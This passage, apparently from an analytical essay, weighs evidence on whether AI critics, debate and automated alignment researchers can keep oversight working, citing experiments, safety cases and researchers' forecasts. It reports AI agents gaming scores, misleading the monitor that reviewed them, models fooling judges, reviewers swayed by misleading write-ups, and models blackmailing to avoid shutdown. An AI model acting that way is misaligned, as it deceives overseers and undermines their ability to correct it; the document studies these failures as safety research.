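None of the researchers had predicted any of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as about ten across hundreds of hours of work. The researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks, and they had used the chatbot replies for the main experiment because that task was harder to game. Still, testing on data from a different source, a standard safeguard, did not expose the tricks that relied on patterns in the math and code data, because the new data had the same patterns.

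People could recognize all of these tricks as cheating once they saw them. Wen and colleagues also said that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with the ideas would have. That fits Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation, in the field where his case most depends on it. But the researchers already knew from a score which ideas worked, so they mainly had to check that the agents hadn't cheated to get it. They expected that agents rewarded only for results would eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

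### Ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner closed several of these loopholes. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in small open models. The agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, never saw the test questions, and didn't know that an extra benchmark existed. Before each training run, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it couldn't revise the paper after seeing the results. A monitoring model compared the paper with the code and rejected methods that broke the rules.

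The researchers scored a method on each benchmark by the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, a measure similar to PGR. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one benchmark's score.

For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The comparison with people is less impressive because the 28 human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. A more useful finding is that starting agents from a human researcher's idea made no clear difference to their results.

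The experiment also shows that a score can leave out important harm to a model. The researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss quite large losses. On a test of following instructions, the selected methods made the models worse for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the test had too few questions to distinguish drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points from chance. People have to think of measuring such a loss and then decide whether it is acceptable.

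Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to Leike's plan, in which a model helps to align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% on automated audits for the ten problems, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. It used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic describes as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. However, the two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The audits had no answer key, so the result depends on whether an AI auditor found the misbehavior that matters.

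A monitor found cheating in 39 (2.4%) of the 1,601 methods that agents proposed in the study. In 26 cases, the agent had rerun the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it had tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposal. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem. But Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and reviewed suspected cheating, so the reviewer may have had the same blind spots as the agents.

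The agents also tended to propose similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique. That isn't a problem when a benchmark can show which methods work, but it would matter in a safety assessment, where skeptics worry about studies that all share a mistaken assumption.

### Does PGR measure the hard part?

Leike and his colleagues started with weak-to-strong supervision for a reason he gave in his April post. He wrote that most alignment research isn't very crisp, and that progress on weak-to-strong supervision would let agents work on fuzzier problems, where people can provide only weak supervision. Anthropic gives the example of training Claude to scope research projects. People would act as the weak teacher, and a method that had recovered nearly all of the gap on other tasks might do so here too.

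Nobody could check whether the skill carried over to well-scoped research projects, because nobody has a reliable set of labels for them. Bowkis and colleagues say this problem applies to any attempt to train on an easier task and hope for transfer, since researchers can't measure the transfer if they can't evaluate the harder task. The April study gives some reason for caution. One method that worked on math made results worse on code, and the researchers discovered this only because both tasks had labels.

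Another difficulty is the kind of mistake the teacher makes. The label-correcting method works because the stronger model often knows better than its teacher. Now suppose that A is the better reply, but the stronger model has absorbed the same misconception as the people who supervise it. It puts an 80% chance on B, and the teacher also picks B. With the same error rate as before, the method gives B a probability of

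0.8 × 0.6 / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.86

The method has made the model more confident in the mistake. A nineteenth-century physicist teaching a model trained on the physics of the time would have had this problem, because both would have believed in the aether. Human preferences between chatbot replies can't be used to detect this problem, because those preferences define the right answer.

PGR does measure how well a method draws out what a strong model already knows when its teacher is unreliable, which is important. If the model doesn't share most of people's mistakes about alignment, a method with a high PGR could help a great deal, but the score can't show whether the model shares them. Supporters partly accept this. Wen and colleagues write that the key bottleneck is shifting from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations, which is close to what Africa had argued a month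 earlier.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why good measures may be especially scarce in alignment research. An AI that trades stocks can learn from its profits, first with pretend money and then with real money. An idea for making models more capable is hard to judge by itself, but its effects eventually show up in benchmark results. Alignment research has no safe equivalent, because the most direct test would be to deploy a superintelligence and see whether it causes a catastrophe. The note therefore raises the question of how well progress on measurable goals carries over to goals that are hard to measure. One commenter replied that people also find it hard to do alignment research without a measurable goal. That's true, but it is a reason to doubt human judgments of such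 research, which automated researchers would learn from.

### Judging the work and judging how it was made

People can sometimes trust work they can't check if they know how it was produced. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines who or what produced it. For example, you could evaluate a string theory textbook by working through its arguments, or by checking its authors' reputations and how others reviewed it.

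Most real judgments combine the two. In one of his examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because the story is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. A manager's code review might catch honest mistakes but miss bugs an employee hid on purpose. The review is still good enough if the manager has sound reasons to think the employee isn't hiding any.

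Critique-based oversight mostly evaluates outputs, and Carlsmith considers it an open question how far such methods can go. He doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if AIs debated it for them. He is more hopeful that experts could judge alignment research on par with that of the best human researchers, and Leike's plan requires only this at first.

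When a model's outputs are too hard to judge, researchers could study how its behavior carries over from easier tasks. If people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, researchers can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would give them some reason to trust it on level 3. But a scheming model could behave well on every level that people can grade, so the method works only if researchers can rule out scheming some other way. They could look inside the model for signs of deception. The method also assumes that the step from 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2, which is doubtful if people's own judgment starts to fail at level 3.

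Carlsmith thinks some kinds of research are harder to evaluate than others. Some research aims to improve a number, as the agents' work did in both of Anthropic's studies. Much of alignment research is more like ordinary experimental science, where people also have to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what its results mean. Scientists have a good record at this because they keep testing their ideas against new data. Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or assessing an overall safety strategy before anyone can test it. People can only think and argue about such questions, and in fields like philosophy and futurism this has often failed to settle disagreements.

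This is why he would automate the experimental work first. Automated researchers could then run many experiments on debate, interpretability and detecting scheming, which would improve the methods for evaluating everything else. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher without major conceptual advances that nobody can test.

This seems the most promising route for supporters, but experimental and conceptual work overlap. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even an agent that tests models for misbehavior has to decide which behaviors to look for and how to interpret what the model does. Carlsmith himself accepts that a safety case for the automated researcher would be partly conceptual, since someone has to combine the evidence into an estimate of risk. So far, Anthropic's studies have shown that agents can improve a metric, but not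 that people can reliably judge agents' work when the experiment itself is open to question.

### Auditing what the staff understand

Leike expects experts to be able to follow the work of an automated alignment researcher, but they may not actually do so. There are signs that people at AI companies are starting to lose track of the work their models do. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world" and that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work. This means that Claude completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result, which a person can do without understanding it.

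Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same trend in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of comments that human reviewers left per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for changes with signs of AI use and 46% for other changes. Reviewers may still have been doing about as much work as before, because the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183% over the same period. The same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code would have lowered the rate to about 35%.

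Their proposed remedy is the comprehension audit, which resembles a thesis defense. Independent auditors choose and study a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training procedure. They then call in the people responsible at short notice and question them for up to about ninety minutes. The staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer. The staff must thoroughly understand the design, the implementation and the process behind the work, and know the results well. No individual has to know everything, as long as somebody can answer each important question.

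If the staff fail, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the staff can show they understand the work. Repeated failures can force the company to roll back systems it has already released. Individuals would not face discipline, because fear of punishment would encourage them to cram or cheat.

Auditors would examine only a sample of the work. If a share f of all projects would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

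1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits would be enough to find at least one failure 99% of the time. If only 5% would fail, it would take 90 audits, so auditors would have to look for warning signs such as very little human review.

The audits would test Leike's expectation in practice, since experts who can follow an automated researcher's work should pass. They would also show whether people reached their verdicts by understanding a critic's objections or by deferring to the critic. But people can understand research that is wrong, as the best nineteenth-century physicists would have passed an audit on the aether, which doesn't exist. Staff also wouldn't have to explain the root causes of a model's behavior, since nobody in the industry can yet do so reliably. This exemption makes the audits feasible but leaves out much of what a safety assessment needs to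 establish. No company has piloted the audits yet, and one in a hurry would have a strong incentive to weaken them.

### Borrowing an answer key

Researchers have no answer key for unsolved alignment problems, but they can run experiments on questions whose answers are known and hidden from the participants. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that are easy for specialists and hard for everyone else. The specialists supply the answers, and the experiment measures how much a critic, a debate or other help improves non-specialists' judgments. A team could also use the notes, code and meeting records of a finished project that is too recent for the AI to have seen in training. Non-specialists would draw conclusions from these records with an agent's help, and the team would compare those conclusions with how the project turned out.

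In a more adversarial test, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find the errors with AI assistance. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs in a similar way to train CriticGPT, but in this test an error could also lie in how several papers fit together.

These experiments would test the disputed question much more directly than another round of mathematics problems. Finished projects look especially useful because later results sometimes show that the specialists were wrong at the time. If specialists' opinions were the answer key, a mistake they all shared would count as correct. Planted errors avoid that problem, but they are limited to mistakes that a person or agent already knows how to make.

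## Where the results so far fail to separate the two views

Most of the experiments came out roughly as both supporters and skeptics would have predicted, so they give little reason to prefer either view. A result should change people's minds only to the extent that one side thought it more likely than the other did.

### How far a result should move opinion

Suppose you think supporters and skeptics are equally likely to be right about whether critique-based oversight will keep up with improving models for long enough to matter. An experiment then produces a result that supporters had given a 90% chance and skeptics an 80% chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the supporters are right is now

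0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

If supporters had given the result a 60% chance and skeptics only 10%, the probability would be

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

Supporters were less confident of the second result, but it is much stronger evidence for their view because they thought it six times as likely as the skeptics did.

A test that everyone expects a critic to pass can still be informative if the critic fails. In the first example, supporters gave failure a 10% chance and skeptics 20%, so a failure would lower belief in the supporters' view from 50% to 33%. Leike made a similar point in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wrote that researchers who can't win on "easy mode" shouldn't expect to win on hard mode, but that they could still lose later after winning on easy mode.

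Ten independent weak results like the first would together raise belief from 50% to 76%, which is still less than a single result like the second would raise it. In practice the ten would raise it less, because many of the experiments use similar tasks and judges and so share the same weaknesses.

### What each side expected

Supporters and skeptics have given almost no odds for particular experiments, so all the percentages in this table are rough inferences from their writings. The last column starts from even odds and treats each finding separately.

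| Finding | What supporters expected (inferred odds of the finding) | What skeptics expected (inferred odds of the finding) | Resulting belief in the supporters' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI critiques found more planted flaws | Critics would help (95%) | Most expected this too (85%) | 53% |
| People with an AI's help were often less accurate than the AI alone | People would usually add something (50%) | People would often trust the wrong answer (70%) | 42% |
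| Without training, debate helped some weak judges and not others | Help for most judges able to follow the argument (60%) | Help for some, fading as the gap widens (60%) | 50% |
| A model trained against a judge alone learned to fool it | This is why they want critics (90%) | Training would find the judge's flaws (95%) | 49% |
| Training a critic as well kept accuracy from collapsing on math problems | The critic would keep up (70%) | Possible on crisp tasks with a small gap (40%) | 64% |
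| Critics trained to win fooled the judge unless researchers restricted them | Competition would favor the truth (40%) | Critics would learn tricks too (75%) | 35% |
| More persuasive critics barely helped judges who lacked skill rather than information | More skill would mean better verdicts (30%) | Persuasion and truth would come apart (60%) | 33% |
| AI agents beat human researchers at raising alignment scores and cheated in ways people recognized | Measurable research would be easy to automate (65%) | Agents would do well wherever a score exists (50%) | 57% |
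| Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 | At least some progress (35%) | Little or none (75%) | 32% |
| Models behaved better in automated audits during 2025 | Alignment would keep improving (70%) | Developers would remove the misbehavior they could measure (60%) | 54% |

Other readers would choose different odds, and some rows are sensitive to them. If skeptics had given the critic in the math experiment a 60% chance of preventing a collapse instead of 40%, its success would raise belief to only 54%. Readers also can't multiply the rows together to get an overall verdict, because several come from the same experiments.

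### The results that do separate them somewhat

The best result for supporters is that a critic kept a model's accuracy from collapsing while the model trained against a weaker judge. Many skeptics would have expected the model to learn to exploit the judge despite the critic. But Kenton and colleagues write that they have no detailed explanation of why debate kept the judge reliable, or of why accuracy leveled off below the level reached by training on the correct answers. The result is therefore better evidence that critics can help during training than that they help for the reasons supporters give.

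The same experiments also produced one of the better results for skeptics, since critics fooled the judge until the researchers limited how much they could write. If the table's odds are about right and the two findings are treated as independent, they nearly cancel:

(0.70 / 0.40) × (0.40 / 0.75) = 0.93

That would leave someone who started at 50% at about 48%.

Skeptics can also point to the weak link between debaters' skill and judges' accuracy when judges have all the information but less ability than the debaters. After Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, other researchers tested seven debaters and four judges on grade-school math problems and found that more persuasive debaters did not tend to produce more accurate verdicts. This counts against the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute, though the debaters hadn't trained against each other and may not have been skilled enough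 for the claim to apply.

Of the results in the table, the disappointing year on fuzzy tasks shifts belief the most. But it would hardly separate the two views if, as Leike guesses in *Alignment is not solved*, the labeled tasks were ones where reasoning doesn't help.

Some of the most relevant evidence about fuzzy work comes from using AI rather than from an experiment. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes asking separate copies of Claude to review long, difficult projects by other copies. The reviewers assessed straightforward work reasonably well. On harder work, misleading write-ups sometimes convinced them that a project had succeeded when it hadn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. Their ratings could also be a surprisingly poor guide to progress, partly because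 runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better.

That is close to what skeptics predict, and supporters would have been less likely to expect it. But it is one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on tasks near the limit of the models' abilities. Supporters can reply that separate reviewers did help, and that nobody had trained these reviewers as critics against models that try to mislead them.

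### Why so much evidence separates so little

Researchers need correct answers to tell whether a judge was right, and they have them mainly for mathematics, code and puzzles. Many skeptics expect critics to fail on other kinds of work, so success on these tasks need not change their minds. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic might point out a hidden confound in an experiment, but they say their results don't show this. Even tasks with clear answers are scarce. Most of the benchmarks Elasky and colleagues considered were too easy for current models or had unreliable labels, and debates about one programming benchmark exposed mismatches between its instructions and its tests.

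Tasks with clear right answers can also be unfair to supporters. In Kenton and colleagues' math experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. The answer could still be right even if a critic exposed a faulty step, so the judge might have to solve the whole problem. Debate is supposed to spare the judge that work by narrowing the dispute to one small point, so a poor result on such a task wouldn't count fully against debate.

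The judges in these experiments are usually small models, and the two sides can disagree about how well they stand in for real overseers. In a post on their study, Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation during training. One attempt at a task can already run to millions of tokens, far more than a person could read in time. If they are right, developers will use something close to the weaker AI judges in the experiment. But they also note that their judge and policy had similar designs and training data, and that people overseeing superhuman AI might fail in different ways from an AI judge. A supporter could reasonably treat the experiment as a direct test of oversight, while a skeptic who worries about human judgment would treat it as an analogy.

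It can also be hard to tell why a small judge performed badly. In all three pairs of models that Elasky and colleagues tested on code, judges did much worse when the critic was wrong. They may have followed the critic, or those problems may have been harder.

Experts can still follow much of what current models do. Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), argues that people haven't really faced the problem of overseeing systems smarter than themselves. He writes that AI help is useful for long transcripts only because the models do so much, and that people can still understand the work. Leike broadly agrees. On their account, both sides should expect the good behavior seen so far, because people can notice most problems and correct them.

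Boaz Barak writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models are arguably already past the point where humans can reliably supervise them. If so, continued improvement in alignment is stronger evidence for the supporters' view, because it happened without the safeguard that Hubinger describes. But a commenter on the essay objected that companies keep training against the misbehavior they can observe, so their models will look better over time whether or not the hidden problems shrink.

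Researchers also tend to put more effort into the method they are studying than into its competitors. Elasky and colleagues found that simpler instructions to the judge halved debate's lead over consultancy in one of their pairings on code. They treat the smaller lead as more reliable but didn't repeat the check on the puzzles, where debate led by 14.0 and 15.7 points.

In the math training experiment, Kenton and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for debate and tested several word limits. They also tried two changes to training without a critic, but both made it worse. Neither change targeted the fake comments the policy used to fool the judge, many of which a simple filter might have removed. The filter wouldn't have stopped the policy from finding other tricks, but it would have made it harder for debate to win the comparison.

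Repeated tuning makes a success less informative even if every reported number is accurate. Return to the method that supporters give a 60% chance of winning and skeptics 10%. If researchers try five independent versions and report a success when any of them wins, the chances become

1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99 for supporters

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41 for skeptics

The reported success now raises belief from 50% to 71% rather than to 86%. Versions of the same method are rarely independent, so the evidence is usually weakened less than this. Readers can also adjust for the weakening when researchers describe their failed attempts, as Kenton and colleagues did.

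Finally, skeptics often expect oversight to fail only with models more capable than today's, and supporters often limit their claim to a range of capability they don't specify. Engels and colleagues estimated success rates of roughly 9% to 14% in three oversight games at a gap of 400 rating points. That could count against Leike's plan or have little bearing on it, depending on how far an automated alignment researcher would be ahead of the people and models overseeing it, which Leike has never quantified.

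### Two complaints about claims that can't fail

A common complaint about skeptics is that nobody can refute them before it is too late. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. According to the book, engineers have to align AI while it is still too weak to kill everyone, and their methods then have to work on the first try once it is strong enough.

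Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reply that AI will pass through many intermediate stages in which people can find and fix problems. They argue that a theory of how training shapes AI should also predict something about weaker systems, and is in effect unfalsifiable if it doesn't. They don't ask for a real hostile superintelligence as proof.

This complaint is fair to anyone who expects oversight to pass every safe test and then fail. They would put the chance of good results today at nearly 100%, so those results can't count against their theory. But they can't then treat every failure by a current model as confirmation, because if such failures made the theory more likely, their absence would have to make it less likely.

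The theory could still be true, and someone who expects oversight to keep working beyond that point also has no safe way to demonstrate it in advance. Other skeptics make predictions that are much easier to test. Hubinger and Greenblatt, for example, both describe problems that could appear in models only somewhat more capable than today's.

Skeptics complain in turn that supporters lower the bar after each failure. For example, after the disappointing work on fuzzy tasks, Leike wrote that his plan to automate alignment research might not depend on solving them. By his own rule about easy mode, that failure should have made him more worried about harder tasks.

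Changing a plan after a bad result is sensible, though, and Leike reported the result himself. He said in 2026 that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever, mainly because models had become better behaved. Someone can, without contradiction, become more confident in the overall plan and less confident in AI critics. The mistake would be to count the plan's later successes as evidence for critics if the plan no longer relied on them.

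Both complaints would be much weaker if each side said when it expects things to change. In an older online discussion, one participant asked a skeptic when training on human feedback would break down. The skeptic expected it to fail with opaque models that act very independently and understand their own situation well. That answer is more useful than "at superintelligence", but it includes no way to measure either property. The questioner thought the timing was enormously important, because a method that works until AI is slightly beyond human level could produce AI that helps with the next step.

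### Researchers who have scored their own forecasts

Few researchers have checked their past predictions, and even fewer of them had made predictions about oversight. In December 2024, Ajeya Cotra registered answers to 11 questions about general AI progress over the following year, and she later scored them in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and had greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. The questions also covered OpenAI's risk categories and public attention to AI, but not whether anyone could reliably judge what the models produced.

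In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger reviewed three forecasts from a presentation he gave in early 2024, each about a way that training might produce a model with bad goals. He had given the first, misalignment from pre-training alone, a 5–10% chance of becoming a catastrophic problem, and he lowered this to 1–5%. He had put the second, in which further training brings out a misaligned character, at 10–15%. It had since appeared, but only in forms that people could easily detect. He had considered the third the most likely, at 20–25%, but it had hardly been tested because it required far more training on long real-world tasks than developers had done.

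Leike wrote an internal memo in 2025 when he was getting nervous about models that deceive and cheat. He later said it "didn't age well", because simple changes to training had worked better than he expected. Since the memo isn't public, nobody outside Anthropic can check how specific its predictions were.

Greenblatt has reconstructed some of what he believed in 2024, partly from unpublished notes. He thinks he would have given about a 2% chance that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would be scheming, if developers kept using similar methods. He had also expected companies not to release models that obviously cheated, because he thought they could easily train the cheating away, and he now says that was wrong. He came to think that misalignment was technically easier to deal with than he had believed, but that companies were handling it worse. A debate about whether critics work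 could easily miss that second change, since a good method doesn't help if companies are too rushed to use it well.

Greenblatt has also made forecasts that people can score in April 2027. In his Redwood Research essay, he gives a 70% chance that the overselling and cheating he saw will be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI, and a 45% chance that they will be almost completely gone. Both forecasts are for tasks about as hard for the models of 2027 as his tasks were for the models he used. Supporters would probably expect an improvement too, so we would learn little about who is right if the forecasts came true. He also thinks similar problems will very likely persist on work that is extremely hard to check. Supporters would be less inclined to accept that prediction, but he gives no percentage or deadline for it.

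## Results that each side says would change its view

Supporters of critique-based oversight have named more results that would change their minds than skeptics have, partly because supporters are proposing a plan, which has parts that can visibly fail. In the table, "explicit" means someone said the result would matter to their view, and "implied" means it follows from their argument. "Not found" means no such result turned up in the person's main essays and discussions about oversight, though they may have named one elsewhere.

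| Who | Result that should change their view | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | Alignment research turns out to be no easier to judge than to produce | Explicit |
| Leike | Current models turn out to be much harder to align | Explicit |
| Leike | Bigger models or harder tasks show a large discriminator-critique gap | Implied |
| Leike | Models become dangerous before they become useful for alignment research | Implied |
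| Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving | One of the assumptions behind their safety case fails | Explicit |
| Christiano | Someone finds real flaws that stay hard to confirm after a critic points them out | Explicit |
| Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving | Researchers solve the open problems in supervising fuzzy research | Explicit |
| Wentworth | Deep audits of delegated work find few serious flaws | Implied |
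| Hubinger | Each model catches as much of its successor's sabotage as the last one did | Implied |
| Greenblatt | Oversight holds up against much more capable models that try to subvert it | Implied |
| Yudkowsky | None | Not found |

### Leike's conditions

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike wrote that if NeurIPS reviewers agreed no more often than chance, people should count that as evidence against automating alignment research. The reviewers did agree more often than chance, but by much less than he thought. Anthropic's 2026 experiments with automated researchers tested more directly whether research is easier to verify than to produce. People found the agents' ideas much quicker to verify than to invent, but only when a score showed which ideas worked. Verification therefore seems easier for research with a score, but the question remains open for other research.

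Leike's second explicit condition is the only one that clearly changed his view. He wrote in 2022 that if current systems were substantially harder to align, people should worry more about future ones. In early 2025 this seemed to be happening. According to *Alignment is not solved*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 set records for deception. Leike became nervous enough to write his internal memo. Fairly simple additions to the training data then reduced one kind of misbehavior, which included blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, to almost zero from Sonnet 4.5 onward, and his confidence recovered.

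That episode is better evidence about training than about critics. A reader asked Leike whether developers were only treating symptoms. He answered that researchers had so far had to push models hard to make them misaligned, and could then train the misalignment away. This suggests he should also worry if a model became misaligned without being pushed and stayed misaligned after more training.

A large discriminator-critique gap would count against Leike's plan only if people had to discard too much work, and he didn't say how much that would be. He argued that people could discard any work whose flaws or merits a model couldn't explain, and that alignment research could tolerate the loss. His team struggled to produce a clean example of the gap, even with a code dataset made for the purpose, but he thought one might appear in larger models or on harder tasks. The Google DeepMind critic that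 struggled to persuade its judge of the truth may be an example, though the judge may have been at fault.

The last condition concerns the order in which models gain skills. Leike told Filan that researchers could measure how well a model lies, or copies itself out of a company's computers, and compare that with how much it helps with alignment research. He called the order an empirical question. In his 2022 essay, he predicted that fairly mundane systems could prove useful before they posed catastrophic risks. The agents that raised alignment scores in 2026 are evidence for his prediction, at least for measurable work.

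### Did the fuzzy-task result move him?

The disappointing year on fuzzy tasks is the best test of whether these conditions actually change anyone's view. Leike calls automated alignment research "a hard fuzzy task", yet he ended that year more optimistic than ever. He asked whether progress on fuzzy tasks was critical, answered "Not necessarily", and listed ways to manage without it.

So the result changed his view of what the plan needs, but he still thinks it will probably work. That is reasonable if the alternatives are sound, and he conceded to Pfau that fuzzy tasks were one of the plan's biggest weak points. But one alternative seems to conflict with his 2022 essay, which warned that developers are "flying blind" if they rely mainly on generalization, meaning that a model's training on some tasks carries over to others, because they may not learn that generalization has stopped working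 until far too late. In 2026 his team hoped that methods developed on labeled tasks would carry over to fuzzier research, where people could supervise only weakly and nobody could measure how well the methods had carried over.

Leike has not said what would count as failure of the alternatives. One possibility is that experts can't follow the work of a human-level automated researcher. Leike claims they will understand it because alignment research is their own field. If they couldn't, he would lose the main reason he gives for thinking that people can avoid the harder problem of overseeing superintelligence.

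He also suggested results that should change doubters' minds. In 2022 he asked whether it would count if an automated researcher wrote papers on embedded agency that specialists considered real progress. Embedded agency is the study of how an agent can reason about a world that it is part of. He also asked about new insights into the internals of language models that helped people understand them. Such insights would be better evidence than the papers, because other researchers could test them by using them to predict or change what a model does. The papers' value as evidence would rely on specialists' approval, which many skeptics distrust.

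The third example in Leike's essay was an AI that proves theorems for a computer to check, which he thought would clearly help with the mathematical side of alignment. AI can now do this at a very high level, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed. This success is unlikely to persuade many skeptics, though, since few of them doubted that AI could do well where a computer checks every step. Christiano made a similar complaint about the essay as a whole. He agreed with most of its high-level points, but said that many of its reasons for optimism were things he had strongly expected to work. He also said that it left out the things that hadn't worked yet.

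### What would sink the debate safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 for a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for about 12 hours in a datacenter with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacenter. Before anyone uses the paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times, and the paper has to pass every debate.

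The argument has four steps:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play about as well as they can.
2. Debaters who play that well are wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that share small while the agent is in use.
4. An agent that is wrong so rarely can't cause unacceptable harm.

The fourth step depends on a calculation that the sketch describes without giving numbers. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, bad actions occur independently, and it needs ten of them to sabotage a paper. If 0.1% of its actions are bad, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 9 million. If 1% are bad, the chance is 54%, so a rough estimate of the error rate is not enough.

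An average error rate doesn't show whether an agent's bad actions are concentrated in one run. An agent that behaved perfectly in nine runs and took ten bad actions in the tenth would have the same 0.1% error rate as one that took a single bad action in each run. Resetting the datacenter makes it harder for the agent to spread one act of sabotage over several runs, but it wouldn't by itself stop the agent from concentrating its bad actions in one.

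The sketch rests on five main assumptions, each of which can fail in its own way:

| Assumption | How it could fail | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Training explores the strategies that would earn high rewards | A debater avoids a winning objection so that training won't reinforce it | The debaters could settle into dishonest play |
| Obfuscated arguments don't win | Neither debater can find the flaw in a false argument | The judge accepts false claims |
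| Human input is good enough | People share a bias about the small claims they have to judge | Training rewards the same wrong answers every time |
| Conclusions are stable | Small changes in the probabilities overturn the conclusion | The protocol gives no answer |
| The stakes are low | A few bad actions are enough for serious harm | A low error rate no longer protects anyone |

A shared human bias is a worse failure than an unstable conclusion. If a conclusion is unstable, the protocol withholds an answer, which is safe but useless, so the plan fails only if this happens on many of the questions that matter. With a shared bias, running more debates doesn't help. If each debate misses a flaw in a paper 20% of the time, five independent debates would all miss it only 0.03% of the time, but all five would miss a flaw that people can't recognize.

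Buhl and colleagues didn't claim that the assumptions held. They didn't know how to guarantee enough exploration, though they proposed several ideas, such as freezing one debater and training the other further to see whether it had been holding back. They left the evidence for stability blank and concluded that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". In an April 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau likewise called existing methods inadequate for scalable oversight, even when models aren't deceptive.

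Three of the four authors have since become more doubtful about two of the assumptions, which is the clearest case of people on the debate side acting on conditions they had set themselves. The sketch treated research inside an AI company as a low-stakes setting and limited it to questions on which the authors expected people to have less systematic bias. A year later, Buhl, Pfau and Irving joined Bowkis in arguing that alignment research includes many tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They also argued that one overconfident safety assessment could lead to a catastrophic deployment, which makes at least that kind of research high-stakes. They don't present this as a retraction, and the sketch's agent answers narrower questions than an overall safety assessment does.

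An earlier experiment changed the field's view of debate. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he had hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI to run debates between people about physics problems, before judges who didn't know the answers. Barnes repeatedly found ways for dishonest debaters to win and changed the rules to stop them, until she reached obfuscated arguments, which she couldn't fix. In August 2026, Irving said there was still no good solution, although he and others had hoped prover-estimator debate would be one.

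Irving, Pfau and others founded the nonprofit Resolution in 2026 to pursue several approaches to alignment, "all of which could fail". They also say that debate is useless if practical training can't reach the honest play that the theory recommends. Guan and Hou's small experiment didn't settle whether it can. The founders chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so that they could say so loudly if they found only obstacles. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* also lists evidence of why alignment is hard among the possible results of the work. These commitments make people more likely to hear about a failure, but Resolution hasn't said how many obstacles, or which ones, would lead it to give up on debate.

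*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers have mostly used theirs to justify deploying a finished system. This criticism is only partly fair to the debate sketch, which its authors wrote before the system existed and used to choose what to study. But it is a good reason to decide in advance what evidence each step needs.

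### What would move the skeptics

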